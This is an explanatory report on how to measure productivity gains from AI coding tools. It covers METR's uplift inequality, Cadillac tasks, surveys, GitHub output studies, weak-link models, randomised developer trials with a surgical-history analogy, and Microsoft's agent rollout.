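METR's example is a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests, which are bundles of code changes sent to colleagues for review. Without AI, each document and each pull request takes an hour, and she does four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends half her day on each kind of work, so she now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

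Uplift on old tasks = (4 × 1 + 4 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1 + 4 × ½) = 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33, or +33%.

Uplift on new tasks = (4 × 1 + 8 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1 + 8 × ½) = 12 ÷ 8 = 1.50, or +50%.

Uplift in value depends on the combined worth of documents and pull requests to her. METR assumes that value is the square root of the product of the two counts, so many of one are worth little without the other. Her day was worth √(4 × 4) = 4 and is now worth √(4 × 8) = 5.66, a gain of 41%.

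The value figure falls between the other two for a reason that doesn't depend on the square root. With the tool, she could have kept her old mix and done a third more of everything, which would have been worth a third more. She chose four documents and eight pull requests instead, so that day must be worth at least as much. Without the tool, the new mix would have taken twelve hours, so she could have done two-thirds of it in a day. She chose four of each back then, so four of each must be worth at least two-thirds of the new mix, and the new mix can't be worth more than one and a half times the old one. This gives METR's inequality:

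uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

Economists have long used the same reasoning to measure the cost of living. When beef gets more expensive, people buy more chicken, so the price increase for last year's shopping basket overstates how much worse off they are, and the increase for this year's basket understates it.

The three figures are close when the tool's effect is modest and diverge as it grows. In METR's more extreme example, a document takes the engineer one hour and a pull request takes five, until AI cuts the pull request to one hour. She used to finish four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and now she finishes four of each. Her old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of eight, and her new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI.

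| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | +100% | +400% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |
| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |

Someone who says "this would have taken me all week" is measuring the uplift on new tasks. People naturally talk about a tool this way, and it gives the highest of the three uplifts. An office with a fixed workload, such as a payroll department that pays the same 400 people every month, will get something close to the uplift on old tasks. Most buyers want to know the uplift in value, which is the hardest to observe.

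### When the order breaks down

The proof of the inequality in *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) assumes that the tool never makes a task slower and that the worker divides a fixed amount of time to get the most value from it. It also assumes that doing twice as much of every task doubles the value, which often isn't true. A team that needs one status report a week gains nothing from a second. If value rose only with the square root of the amount of work, the engineer in the first example would gain 19%, less than any of the three figures for her.

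She must also know where the tool helps, and the experiments on word puzzles and small office tasks suggest that people often don't. Suppose the engineer believes that AI speeds up documents, but it only speeds up pull requests. She enjoys using it on documents, so she now spends six hours a day on them and finishes six, and spends two hours on pull requests and finishes four. Her uplift on old tasks is still 33%, because the tool hasn't changed. Her uplift on new tasks is (6 + 4) ÷ 8, or 25%, and her uplift in value is only 22%. The order has reversed, with the uplift on old tasks now the largest, and she would have done better to leave her day as it was.

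METR lists other reasons why the order can fail. A worker may spend time on tasks the tool does badly because she's learning it or expects it to improve. Employers find it hard to motivate people to use their time well. There is also no agreed way to divide a day into tasks, and the answer depends on the division.

### Work that is worth doing only because it's cheap

Task substitution means shifting time towards tasks that a new tool has made faster. It's a sensible response, but it makes estimates of time saved unreliable. METR calls the extreme case a "Cadillac task", which a person does only because AI has made it quick and which adds much less value than the time saved would suggest.

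Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them started building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, once it could produce a working app from a single request. Earlier, slower tools hadn't been worth the trouble. Work that would have taken him months now took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain. But he had done almost no personal programming before, and they take that as evidence that the apps weren't worth much to him compared with the time they would have taken before.

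Suppose an app would take 100 hours to build by hand and takes one hour with AI, and its owner thinks it's worth three hours of his time. The uplift on that task is a hundredfold, and he can truthfully say that the tool saved him 99 hours. But he is better off by only two hours, the three the app is worth to him minus the one he spent. Cunningham and Whitfill show that uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any amount, since there is no limit to how long a task could have taken by hand.

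They suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers say they are two to ten times as productive while economic growth stays modest. That may be right, but it can't explain why people misjudge how fast they do tasks they have always done.

Substitution can also go unnoticed within a category of work. Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory estimated that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly used it for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for that work by 80%. METR thinks 17% is probably too high, because the calculation applies the saving on the requests people chose to make to everything in the same category. Someone who asks for a translation of one paragraph may save 80% of the time on that paragraph but still translate most documents the old way, and she may ask for translations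 she would once have done without. This problem can arise even though the categories came from a standard list of pre-AI occupational tasks, which makes the estimate look cautious.

### The METR survey

In early 2026 METR asked 349 technical workers about speed and value, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent said that AI made the work three times as fast, while the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For two of these, METR asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

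METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, and was surprised that the difference wasn't larger. Someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that AI builds 30 times as fast has a speed uplift of at least 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if nobody needed the website. An employer who asked the respondents only about speed would have been given a figure at least 1.5 times the one they gave for value.

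The value figures are still opinions. Two of the questions should have produced matching answers, since someone who would need two months without AI to do one month's work would produce half as much value without it, but the answers differed noticeably. Respondents put their value uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 a year later, but how they feel now may have affected their memory of 2025.

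METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may know from METR's earlier trials that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up, and correct for it. They may also correct too much, or do work that AI helps with less. METR tentatively thinks its staff's lower figures are closer to the truth, but it is judging its own staff.

The largest claims didn't hold up well. METR closely read the responses of the seven people who gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could check, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions didn't fit what it knew of the tools. One person seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought speed or quantity described that gain better than value. The other two gave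 too little information to judge.

METR found most respondents through GitHub (a site where developers store and share code), academic directories, social media and its own contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed replied, and it paid about 70% of participants. People with strong views about AI are more likely to finish a long survey about it, so the medians may not describe technical workers generally.

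METR recommends that companies running such a survey ask about value, question managers or people who study productivity, and get a large enough sample. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's internal survey for its small sample and question framing, and concluded that the results were little evidence about risk. Managers have blind spots too, since those who chose the tool are themselves early adopters.

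### From lines of code to releases

Researchers can check finished software without asking anyone's opinion, because programmers leave a record at each stage of their work. They write lines of code, save changes as commits, and group commits into pull requests, which colleagues review before adding them to a project. The project periodically publishes a release, a numbered version for people to use.

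*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers through these stages, using public GitHub activity and Microsoft's records of who used which tools. It compares three generations of AI help. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, from 2025, write and edit code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, also from 2025, work on an assignment independently and submit a pull request.

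The study paired each developer who adopted a tool with one who never visibly did but had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. It avoided comparisons with non-adopters from the same year because some might have been using AI privately. It compared each developer's output with that developer's own average in the 11 weeks before adoption, and treated the effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption as the lasting one.

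People tend to pick up new tools when they're busy, which could make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with two products unrelated to AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro were more active at first, but the increase disappeared. Developers who adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any computer, settled at 23% more commits, compared with 109% for interactive agents. So a busy period could account for some of the measured gain, but probably not most of it.

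| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

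Depending on what it counted, a company could report very different productivity gains for the same developers in the same months. The developers would appear 17 times as productive by lines of code and 30% more productive by releases. The figures usually quoted fall between these, with commits up 180% and projects up 50%.

Demirer and colleagues get the last column by adding the gains from the three generations, which they measured on different groups of people. The autocomplete users subscribed in 2022 and the agent users started in 2025, so the study did not follow any one group from 1 to 2.8. The release figure also rests on a minority of the sample, because they could only use developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. Among interactive agents, Claude Code users released 29% more, while the gains for users of GitHub's own agent and OpenAI's Codex could not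 be distinguished from zero.

The percentages also average individual gains, so they don't measure growth in total work. Suppose one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they make 112 commits instead of 101, which is 11% more. The difference matters because the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. With interactive agents, commits rose 217% among the quarter of developers who had averaged 0.4 a week, and 62% among the quarter who had averaged about 21. An employer whose staff program all day should expect a gain closer to 62%.

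Counting releases can also miss an increase in output. A team that ships on the first Monday of every month makes twelve releases a year, even if an AI tool doubles what each release contains.

### New apps and the people who use them

This report doesn't count software that nobody uses as output. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store was between 30,000 and 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, and reached about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google Play, a long decline stopped and partly reversed. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed little change.

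They then added up how much use each month's new apps got in their first three months, measured by ratings at Apple and by downloads at Google Play and Chrome. They had no comparable usage figures for SourceForge. The totals were roughly flat at Apple and Google Play and continued to fall at Chrome, so use was spread over many more apps. At Apple, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025, and at Chrome the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

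Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations that their data can't distinguish. The extra apps may be worse, because AI lets people publish things they would once have abandoned. Or the apps may be as good as before, but users may need time to find them while search rankings and recommendations show no more apps than they used to. Developers also need several rounds of feedback to improve an app, and the agents had been available for little more than a year.

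Ratings and downloads are also only a rough guide to quality, but the researchers had nothing better. They couldn't see software that companies build for themselves. A scheduling program that a hospital writes for its operating theatres might be the most useful thing AI coding produced that month, but it would have no ratings. Internal software is a large part of what programmers make, so flat usage in the app stores is weak evidence about the total value of AI coding, though it's better evidence against the claim that a flood of new apps is reaching the public.

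### Why a slow stage limits the gain

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which a slow stage of production limits the gain from speeding up the others. Somebody has to review code before it's useful, so if reviewers work no faster, the extra code waits for them.

How much a shortage in the second stage limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one stage can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the two stages are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. At one, adding more of one stage always makes up for some of the shortage in the other, and above one, plenty of the first stage can replace most of the second. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for software, so more of the first stage does little to make up for a shortage in the second.

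The following calculation is a simplification of their model. It has two stages, writing and reviewing, that count equally, and reviewing doesn't change. If writing becomes A times as productive and σ is the elasticity, then

total output = (½ × A^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. If writing becomes 2.8 times as productive, which is the rise in commits, then

total output = (½ × 2.8⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3) = (0.023 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 1.24.

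So a 180% gain in writing raises total output by 24%. As A grows, the first term approaches zero and total output approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so the total gain stays below 26% however fast writing becomes.

| Elasticity | Writing 1.5 times as productive | 2 times | 2.8 times | 10 times | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.47 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
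| 1 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 1.67 | 3.16 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.25, a team has almost all of the gain available from faster writing once writing is twice as fast, so a better writing tool is hardly worth buying. Most of the further gain would come from reviewing, a stage that attracted little enthusiasm. A 20% improvement there would raise the total from 1.24 to 1.47.

The ceiling of 1.26 holds only if people keep spending as much time on writing as before. Developers who write faster can spend the time they save on reviewing. If the team in the example divided its time as well as possible, total output would be about 1.52 instead of 1.24. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out this shift to keep the model manageable, so the calculation is best read as describing a team that has not yet reorganised.

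Their full model has six stages, and they estimated its two unknown numbers from the autocomplete results alone. It fits those results well. For a 228% increase in lines of code, it gives about a 9% increase in releases, compared with a measured 10%. But a model with two adjustable numbers can fit five data points even if the theory behind it is wrong. When they applied the same numbers to interactive agents, the model predicted much smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than they had measured. They think this is because agents also help at later stages, which would mean that the weak link moves to a later stage as the tools improve.

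Other data also suggest that review is a slow stage. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports figures on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. Developers completed about 34% more tasks, but code-review time rose by 441% and bugs per developer by 54%. Faros has a commercial interest in companies worrying about these problems, but the direction of the changes fits the weak-link account.

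### Eight times as much code

Technology companies seldom publish releases per developer and tend to publish figures about code instead. Michels and colleagues point out that the boldest claims about AI coding concern volume or share. Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code, and the payments company Stripe says that its agents produce more than 1,300 accepted pull requests a week. A high share of AI code doesn't mean that a team produces more code. If a team wrote 100 lines a day by hand and now writes 25 by hand and takes 75 from AI, AI's share is 75% and the team still produces 100 lines a day.

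An October 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research made a stronger version of this point, arguing that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very low value. One reader objected that developers are still responsible for what they submit, so the argument implies that the quality of accepted code had fallen a lot.

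Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day to the company's shared code as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated in July how much more research that implied. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding, that AI helped with nothing else, and that research output is the square root of the product of code and everything else. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.83, times the research.

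He found that the answer hardly changes with the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, provided that researchers divide their time sensibly. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers would shift time from coding to other research once coding became fast, so they would have to code at least 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code. If the two are good substitutes, they would spend nearly all their time coding and would need to code only about four times as fast. The answer is between about 2.75 and 3.1 in both cases.

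Kwa discounts his figure because the new code may be less useful than the old code, and he gives three reasons. First, AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In one of METR's trials, developers with AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. Second, staff may write code that is barely worth having. Kwa's example is a web page that one METR project got for visualising the dependencies between its own tasks. Third, people may code more than they should because it has become fun. After these discounts, his central guess is about 2.5.

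| Assumption about the eightfold rise | Research output per researcher |
|---|---|
| New code is as useful as old code | 2.8 times |
| AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
| The same, and AI's code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| Code is 1.5 times as long, and about half of it has very little value | about 1.6 times |

The last row follows from an objection by Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's. Rush agrees that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa inferred too much from a single number. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the code is nearly worthless, the real increase in code is about 2.5 times, and Kwa's formula gives √2.5. Neither of them has the data to settle it. Someone at Anthropic could narrow the range by sampling old and new code and checking how many lines could be removed from each without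 changing what it does.

Kwa's estimate is also in tension with the one from Demirer and colleagues. If the elasticity at Anthropic were 0.25, and researchers divided their time well, they would have to code more than 250 times as fast to merge eight times as much code, which nobody believes. Either coding and the rest of research substitute for each other more easily than the stages of a software project do, or a good deal of the eightfold rise is code that Anthropic could have done without. We can't tell which from the figure for merged code.

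Results are a better measure of output than volume. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team used internal data to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's research, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Despite this wide range, the estimate measures what the company is trying to produce, and the twofold speedup is a quarter of the increase in code.

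### Choosing a measure

1. Write down the decision first. If the tool is meant to get a fixed workload done in fewer hours, time the old tasks. If it's meant to let people do more or better work, the measure has to be about value, and "this would have taken me a week" doesn't count as an answer.
2. List the stages between starting a job and someone using the result, and find the last one that anybody records. For a software team that may be a feature that customers have opened at least once. For an insurer it may be a claim that was paid and not reopened.
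3. Check that it happens often enough. A team that ships ten features a quarter will ship about three more or fewer by luck, which would hide a gain of 20%. In that case, move back one stage, to accepted pull requests for example, and treat the result as an upper limit on the gain in finished work. Lines of code are too far back to be useful.
4. Record how long work waits at the slowest stage, usually review or approval. If that time grows after the tool arrives, the gain is piling up there.
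5. Add one count of failures, such as bugs reported within a month or documents that came back for correction, because people can raise almost any count by lowering their standards.
6. Ask the person who receives the work what they would have gone without. If they wouldn't have missed the new dashboard, leave it out of the total, however long it would have taken to build by hand.
7. Fix all of this before anyone starts using the tool, and don't make the count a target for the people who produce it. The staff with a monthly quota of AI queries met it by asking pointless questions.

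## How to compare work with and without the tool

Once a team decides what to count, it needs something to compare the count with. Doctors faced this problem long before software teams did. A patient who recovers after a treatment might have recovered without it.

### Fifty-one studies of one operation

Cirrhosis scars the liver, and blood backs up in the vein that feeds it. Veins in the esophagus can then swell and burst, which can kill the patient. In the mid-twentieth century, many surgeons treated this problem with a portacaval shunt, which joins the blocked vein to a larger one so that blood bypasses the liver. The operation was long and dangerous, so it was important to know whether it worked.

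Grace, Muench and Chalmers (1966), in *The present status of shunts for portal hypertension in cirrhosis*, sorted 51 studies of the shunt operation by their authors' enthusiasm and by the kind of controls used. Controls are patients who did not have the operation.

| Controls | Marked enthusiasm | Moderate enthusiasm | No enthusiasm | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 7 | 1 | 32 |
| Some, but not chosen at random | 10 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
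| Chosen at random | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Marked enthusiasm appeared in three-quarters of the studies without controls and in none of the four randomised studies. Four is a small number, but if enthusiasm were unrelated to study design, there would be only about a 1% chance that all four would be among the 17 studies without marked enthusiasm.

A study without controls reports how many patients survived, and the reader has to guess how many would have survived without treatment. *Experiments*, a textbook chapter on cause and effect, repeats a physician's story about an eminent Boston surgeon who lectured on his many successful operations. When a student asked whether he had any controls, the surgeon replied angrily that leaving half the patients without surgery would have doomed them. The student asked which half would have been doomed, a question the surgeon couldn't answer without untreated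 patients to compare.

Having some controls didn't solve the problem, because surgeons chose whom to operate on. UC Santa Cruz's *Controlled experiments* explains that they tended to pick people who looked strong enough to survive the operation, so the controls were sicker. The statistics textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves reports that about 60% of the patients who had the operation were alive three years later, whether or not the study was randomised. Among the controls, 60% survived in the randomised studies but only 45% in the non-randomised ones. The operation's apparent 15-point advantage came entirely from comparing fairly healthy people with sicker ones. An office makes the same mistake when people give an AI tool the jobs that look suitable and then compare them with the jobs left over.

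Enthusiasm probably also caused some of the weak designs. A surgeon who is sure an operation saves lives will think it cruel to withhold it and see little need for a comparison. Failures don't necessarily change his mind. Neonatology on the Web's *Retrolental Fibroplasia* quotes a saying ascribed to the ancient physician Galen, that everyone who takes a certain remedy recovers except those it doesn't help, who die, so it fails "only in incurable cases." The chapter's author and his colleagues were tempted to think the same way when they gave a hormone to babies who were losing their sight. A comparative trial failed to confirm their good first impression, but some doctors went on using the hormone because their own results were good.

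*A controlled study of therapeutic portacaval shunt in alcoholic cirrhosis* (1976) followed 89 patients and found that those with shunts bled less often but did not live longer, and more often had lasting brain problems caused by the liver disease. Surgeons who judged the operation by bleeding, which they could see, had good reason to be pleased with it.

Sir Robert Shields, a Scottish surgeon, described the usual pattern in a comment on a later version of the shunt operation, printed with *Small-Diameter PTFE Portosystemic Shunts*. An enthusiastic group tries a new shunt on a few carefully selected patients and reports excellent results. Other groups then try it on more patients, chosen less carefully, and pessimism sets in.

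### METR's 2025 trial

METR ran the best-known randomised test of AI tools on real work in the first half of 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. They worked on well-known projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had an average of five years' experience on their projects.

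Each developer in the trial listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split any that would take more than two hours. For each job, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A virtual coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any tool or none, and if it wasn't, the developer could use a search engine but no generative AI. Developers did the jobs in any order, submitted the code for the project's usual review, made the changes that reviewers asked for, and recorded how long they had spent before and after review. Most also recorded their screens. After the trial, they estimated how much AI had changed their speed.

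They completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result.

| | Change in time per job with AI allowed | A job that takes two hours without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1 hour 31 minutes |
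| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 2 hours 23 minutes |

The developers believed that AI had saved them about 24 minutes on a two-hour job, but it had added about 23. People in the experiments on the efficiency-gain illusion made the same kind of error about tasks lasting a minute or two. The developers' own time records showed the slowdown. They could report accurately how long each job took, but nobody did the same job twice, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

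The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without, so they knew fairly well which jobs would be long. But they were wrong about how the tool would affect the time jobs took.

Forecasts also helped correct for chance differences between the two groups of jobs. Jobs with AI allowed took 34% longer on a simple average, but developers had forecast, before the coin toss, that those jobs would take slightly longer anyway. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this difference, which reduced the estimate to 19%. The 95% confidence interval, a range meant to allow for chance, runs from 2% to 39% longer.

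### Why the developers were slower

Researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to compare how developers spent their time with and without AI. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing requests, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They were also idle a little more. Waiting for answers took only 4% of their time, so a faster model would not have helped much.

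Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, so they needed less help, and they lost more time on the jobs they knew best. The projects were large and old. The AI didn't know the unwritten rules the developers had absorbed over the years. Its output was unreliable, so developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to what they accepted. The developers were also too optimistic about how much the AI would help.

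Over-optimism probably matters more than its place in a list of five factors suggests. Developers could choose not to use the AI, so anyone who cared only about speed and always judged correctly whether it would help would never have been slower. Some may have accepted slower work because it was less tiring, and several said AI made the work easier. Becker and colleagues found the evidence on this unclear.

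People have criticised the trial on several grounds, and the answers vary in strength.

The most common complaint is that the developers didn't know the tools. Most of them used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and only 44% had used it before. Becker and colleagues reply that developers with Cursor experience were slowed about as much as the rest, and that developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. But the one developer who had used Cursor for more than 50 hours did get faster. Becker and colleagues accept that much longer practice might help, though one developer is too few to settle the question.

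Another complaint is that the study had only 16 developers. Their 246 jobs make the estimate for this group reasonably precise, but the results may not apply to other developers. The lower end of the interval is also close to zero, so the conclusion that AI did not speed these developers up by anything close to 20% is much safer than the conclusion that it slowed them down by 19%.

The trial may also have compared unequal amounts of work. With AI allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast, so they may have done more on each job than they had planned, which would hide a benefit. Other evidence weighs against this explanation. Developers reported spending about as long on changes after review with AI as without it, and the quality looked similar. Those who said their jobs had grown were also slowed less than the others.

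Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the setting was unusual and say that people working on small new projects, or on code they don't know, could gain a lot from AI. The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of February to June 2025, mostly Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, so it isn't an estimate for later ones. The developers' mistake about their own speed may persist with newer tools, because it didn't obviously depend on which model they were using.

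### Why other trials found gains

Earlier trials had found that AI made developers faster. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises the main ones. Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot finished in 55.8% less time. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found that those with access to an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks.

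These results are compatible with METR's because the trials tested different things. Peng's programmers all wrote the same small program from scratch, and the AI had almost certainly seen many like it in training. Cui's developers did their ordinary jobs, with access to the tool assigned at random. But Cui counted completed tasks, and Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise such a count if people split the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this by defining the jobs before randomizing them. Cui's less experienced developers also gained more, and METR's developers were very experienced.

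A buyer can learn more by asking which of these trials resembles her office than by averaging them. If her new recruits write small programs from scratch, she has reason to expect a result closer to Peng's. METR's result is a better guide for senior staff maintaining a twenty-year-old system, though the tools have improved since that trial.

### The jobs that went missing

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR (2026) reported the results in February but called them unreliable.

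| | Change in time per job with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, the ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, the 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so on these numbers alone AI might have made no difference. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than the estimates, because the people and jobs most likely to show a large saving had dropped out.

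Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. One from the first trial was torn, wanting to help but saying, "I really like using AI!" Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks off their lists because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

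An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that all jobs take equally long by hand, and that AI saves 4% of the time on six jobs in ten and 60% on the other four. The average saving is

0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 60% = 26.4%.

If developers keep those four jobs off the list, the trial will show a saving of 4%. The coin toss is still fair and the result is correct for the jobs on the list, but it doesn't answer the question people were asking.

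Dropping jobs after the coin toss is worse than never submitting them, because it makes the two groups unequal. Suppose a developer submits a 20-hour job, is assigned to do it by hand, and never gets round to it. Those 20 hours are left out of the average for work without AI. Had he been assigned to use AI and finished the job in two hours, those two hours would have been included in the average for work with AI. Some developers did leave more jobs unfinished when assigned to work by hand, and one finished none of those jobs.

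METR's conclusion that the true gain is larger than its estimate holds only if developers had some idea of where the tool helped. They withheld the jobs on which they expected AI to help most, but the first trial had shown that developers' expectations could be badly wrong. A developer may also refuse to do a job by hand because it is boring, not because it would take 18 extra hours. I'd guess that the developers did have some idea, but I'm an outsider and my guess is worth little here. METR itself calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

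Enthusiasm isn't the only reason people stayed away from the study, since METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Time measurements had also become less reliable, because a developer who sets an agent to work and does something else for 40 minutes can't easily say how long the first task took.

Enthusiasts made the shunt operation look better than it was by choosing the patients most likely to do well. In METR's second trial, enthusiasts kept out the jobs most likely to show a benefit, which probably made the tool look less useful than it was. Lowering every result therefore won't correct for enthusiasm.

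Thomas Chalmers, who co-wrote the shunt review, told doctors to "randomize the first patient" (Dickersin and Chalmers, 2014, *Thomas C Chalmers (1917-1995)*). If they randomize from the day a treatment arrives, nobody has yet come to rely on it. An employer can do the same by randomly assigning work with and without a new tool in its first week, though that is also when novelty is strongest and skill is lowest. A year later, few of the people who like the tool will agree to give it up for half their work.

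METR listed other ways to continue:

- Shorter and more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, so that fewer people drop out or withhold jobs.
- Fixed jobs that METR chooses. Developers can't then withhold any, but the jobs may not resemble their real work.
- A coin toss for each developer rather than each job. Nobody has a reason to withhold a particular job, but people who dread a month without AI are even more likely to refuse, and the trial needs far more people to detect the same effect.
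- Records of real work, careful questionnaires and tests of what agents can do alone. METR ran a questionnaire a few months later, the one in which technical workers gave lower figures for value than for speed.

In August 2026, Michels and colleagues still singled out METR's first trial as the earliest independent randomised trial in the literature they reviewed. They discussed it alongside monitoring data from companies, which cover far more people but involve no random assignment.

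### Microsoft's rollout

In early 2026, Microsoft gave its engineers Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two command-line agents that developers use by typing requests in a text window. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used company records to estimate that engineers who adopted the tools merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have.

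It is hard to estimate what engineers would have merged without the tools, because the tools weren't assigned at random. The researchers compared engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January with engineers who never used one. They divided the non-users at random into ten groups and measured how the users' daily output had risen and fallen with that of each group over the previous 461 days. They used this pattern to predict what the users would have merged over the next 115 days without the tools. The users merged 24.0% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. This method is called a synthetic control because it combines several real groups into an artificial comparison group.

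A more familiar method is matching, in which researchers pair each user with a similar non-user and drop anyone who has no good match, as *Experiments* explains. Demirer and colleagues did something like this with developers on GitHub. Matching removes recorded differences, such as past output, seniority or team size, but not unrecorded ones. Suppose two engineers each merged three pull requests a week last autumn, and one of them starts a new project in January. She tries the tool because she has a lot of code to write, and she would write more code even without it, but her records still match the other engineer's. A surgeon's unrecorded impression that a patient is strong enough for an operation causes the same problem when researchers compare patients who had surgery with those who didn't.

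The synthetic control has the same limit. It removes the effect of anything that affects users and non-users alike, such as Christmas or a company-wide deadline, and it adjusts for users who were always more productive. It doesn't remove the effect of something that happened only to users and only in January. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked part of this by pretending that the tools had arrived on 6 October 2025. The estimated change was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%, which is consistent with no effect, as expected. That is good evidence that the method doesn't generally produce false gains. But the October test can't show how much the new projects that some engineers started in January affected the results.

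The gain didn't fade much, which counts against novelty as the whole explanation. It was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, and the drop could be due to chance. Four months is still a short time, though.

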